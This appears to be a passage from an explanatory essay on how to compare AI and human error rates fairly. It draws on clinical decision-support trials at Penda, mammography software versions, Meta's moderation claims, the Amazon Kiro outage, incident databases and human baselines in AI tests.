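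The published reductions imply that the panel found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 50% with it. Staff filed only 12 patient safety reports in the whole study, seven from the AI group and five from the other. Many of the errors the panel found would never have harmed anyone, so the two counts measure different things. But a company that relied on safety reports would have found a rate about 30% higher with the tool. The interval around that figure runs from about a third of the other group's rate to five times it, which is too wide to show whether the tool raised or lowered the rate.

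The physicians' ratings have weaknesses too. The physicians judged the notes, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write longer ones, so part of the improvement may be in record-keeping rather than care. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error. Among patients whom Penda reached after eight days, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

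The median visit also took longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes against 13.0. Treatment errors would be roughly 31% lower per hour of clinicians' time, but much of that reduction comes from seeing fewer patients, so the 13% reduction per visit is the figure that matters to a patient.

A later trial at Penda measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

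The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the groups' patients came from different clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. Randomly assigning 103 clinicians balances the groups less reliably than randomly assigning 9,000 patients, so the analysts had to adjust for clinic, much as road researchers adjust for place. Notes and treatment plans were again better with the tool, but the study did not confirm a fall in treatment failures.

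### What random assignment leaves open

Both Penda studies were too small to measure rare harms. Korom and colleagues found no safety report in which the tool's advice had caused harm. By the rule of three, such harm could still occur in as many as one visit in 6,900, or 58 times a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits, even if staff noticed every case. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions.

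Results may also differ at a new site. During the study's first month, before Penda began coaching clinicians to act on the warnings, treatment errors fell by 4%, which could have been due to chance. A clinic that installs the software without this coaching might see no larger reduction.

Software changes raise the same question as they do for robotaxis. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* later reported that version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, while version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. The newer version would therefore send a different set of women's scans to a second radiologist.

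Without random assignment, even good data can easily lead to an unfair comparison. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations that used an earlier version of Penda's tool. They had safety concerns about 37% of the clinicians' first notes and found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of the AI's responses. These rates don't measure how much safer the AI was than the clinicians, because the clinicians started with a patient, the AI started with their notes, and the reviewers asked different questions about each. Clinicians also chose when to consult the tool, and did so in only 47% of visits.

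### Checking claims from companies

Meta makes a claim similar to those of robotaxi companies. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that AI caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes smaller average gains from November, with AI making 13% fewer mistakes than humans and finding 10% more violations.

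Meta published no counts with either claim, so the denominator is unclear. Suppose people make 100 removals, 10 of them wrong, and the AI finds twice as many real violations, 180 instead of 90. If the number of mistakes falls by 60%, the AI makes 4 wrongful removals. If the share of removals that are wrong falls by 60%, from 10% to 4%, the AI makes 7.5 wrongful removals, only 25% fewer than people.

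The choice of people and cases matters just as much. Before using a system, Meta compares its decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If the 13% reduction came from such a test on the same posts, it would be a fairly strong result, because routing couldn't explain it. Routing could easily explain a reduction measured in everyday work, though. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI did half of Meta's content review by June 2026, while people keep the most complex decisions. In the example above, sorting by difficulty raised the human error rate by 82%, and a 15% increase would be enough to create a false 13% reduction.

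An average can also hide the places where a system does badly. Meta says its newer systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, but employees told the Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English. Separate results for each language would show whether they do worse outside English. Sample size is the smallest problem, because a test with about 870 human mistakes would have a good chance of detecting a true 13% reduction in mistakes, and Meta reviews far more posts than that requires.

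Customer service offers a simpler example of mismatched counts. In *Zendesk's CEO Says AI Is Already More Reliable Than Humans*, the head of the software company compares human "mistakes" with AI "hallucinations" (invented statements). But an AI can be wrong without inventing anything. In the review of Penda's earlier tool, 50 responses contained hallucinations and 115 contained potentially harmful advice, so at least 65 of the potentially harmful responses contained no hallucination.

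Claims for and against AI coding tools lack exposure data. After a December 2025 outage involving its coding agent Kiro, Amazon said it had not seen evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, The Decoder reports. Amazon blamed access controls that an engineer had misconfigured. Internal documents had at first named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", according to Fortune (2026). Neither statement includes an incident rate. If AI made 80% of code changes and played a part in 60% of incidents, most incidents would involve AI, but the incident rate per change would be 63% lower for AI changes than for other changes. A fair count of incidents involving AI would include the engineer's mistake, since the engineer and the tool were working together.

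### Incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents can't supply the missing rates. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers incidents from news articles. Its entry on the Kiro case, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), describes at least two outages, one lasting 13 hours. Another entry, *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), lists the industry, the people affected, the type of harm, the severity and the AI's task, but not how much anyone uses the system or how often people doing the same work cause similar harm.

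The number of entries depends on how much people use AI and on what journalists cover. If entries doubled while use tripled, entries per use would fall by a third. The Meta entry is also classed as a "hazard", a separate category from incidents, so adding up all the entries would mix possible harm with actual harm. Such databases are still useful for learning what can go wrong.

### Human baselines in tests of AI models

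When data from real use are missing, companies often rely on tests in which people and models do the same tasks. The human baselines in these tests are often poor. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found small or convenience samples of people, different test questions for people and models, and results with no measure of uncertainty. The paper adds that claims of human-level performance depend on the mix of tasks and on which people took the test.

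*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same tasks, instructions and tools as the model, and recruiting a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a question about general ability, but a tool that reads mammograms should be compared with radiologists. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the model's. Developers without a human baseline have to explain why.

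Even a careful human baseline may include help from AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build and improve AI agents, describes baselines without AI as rare in such tests. In its own baseline, two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours and could use an AI coding assistant. On most tasks, the AI scored below the better of the two people. This baseline suits an employer whose staff already use such assistants, but it can't show whether the AI would beat a person without one.
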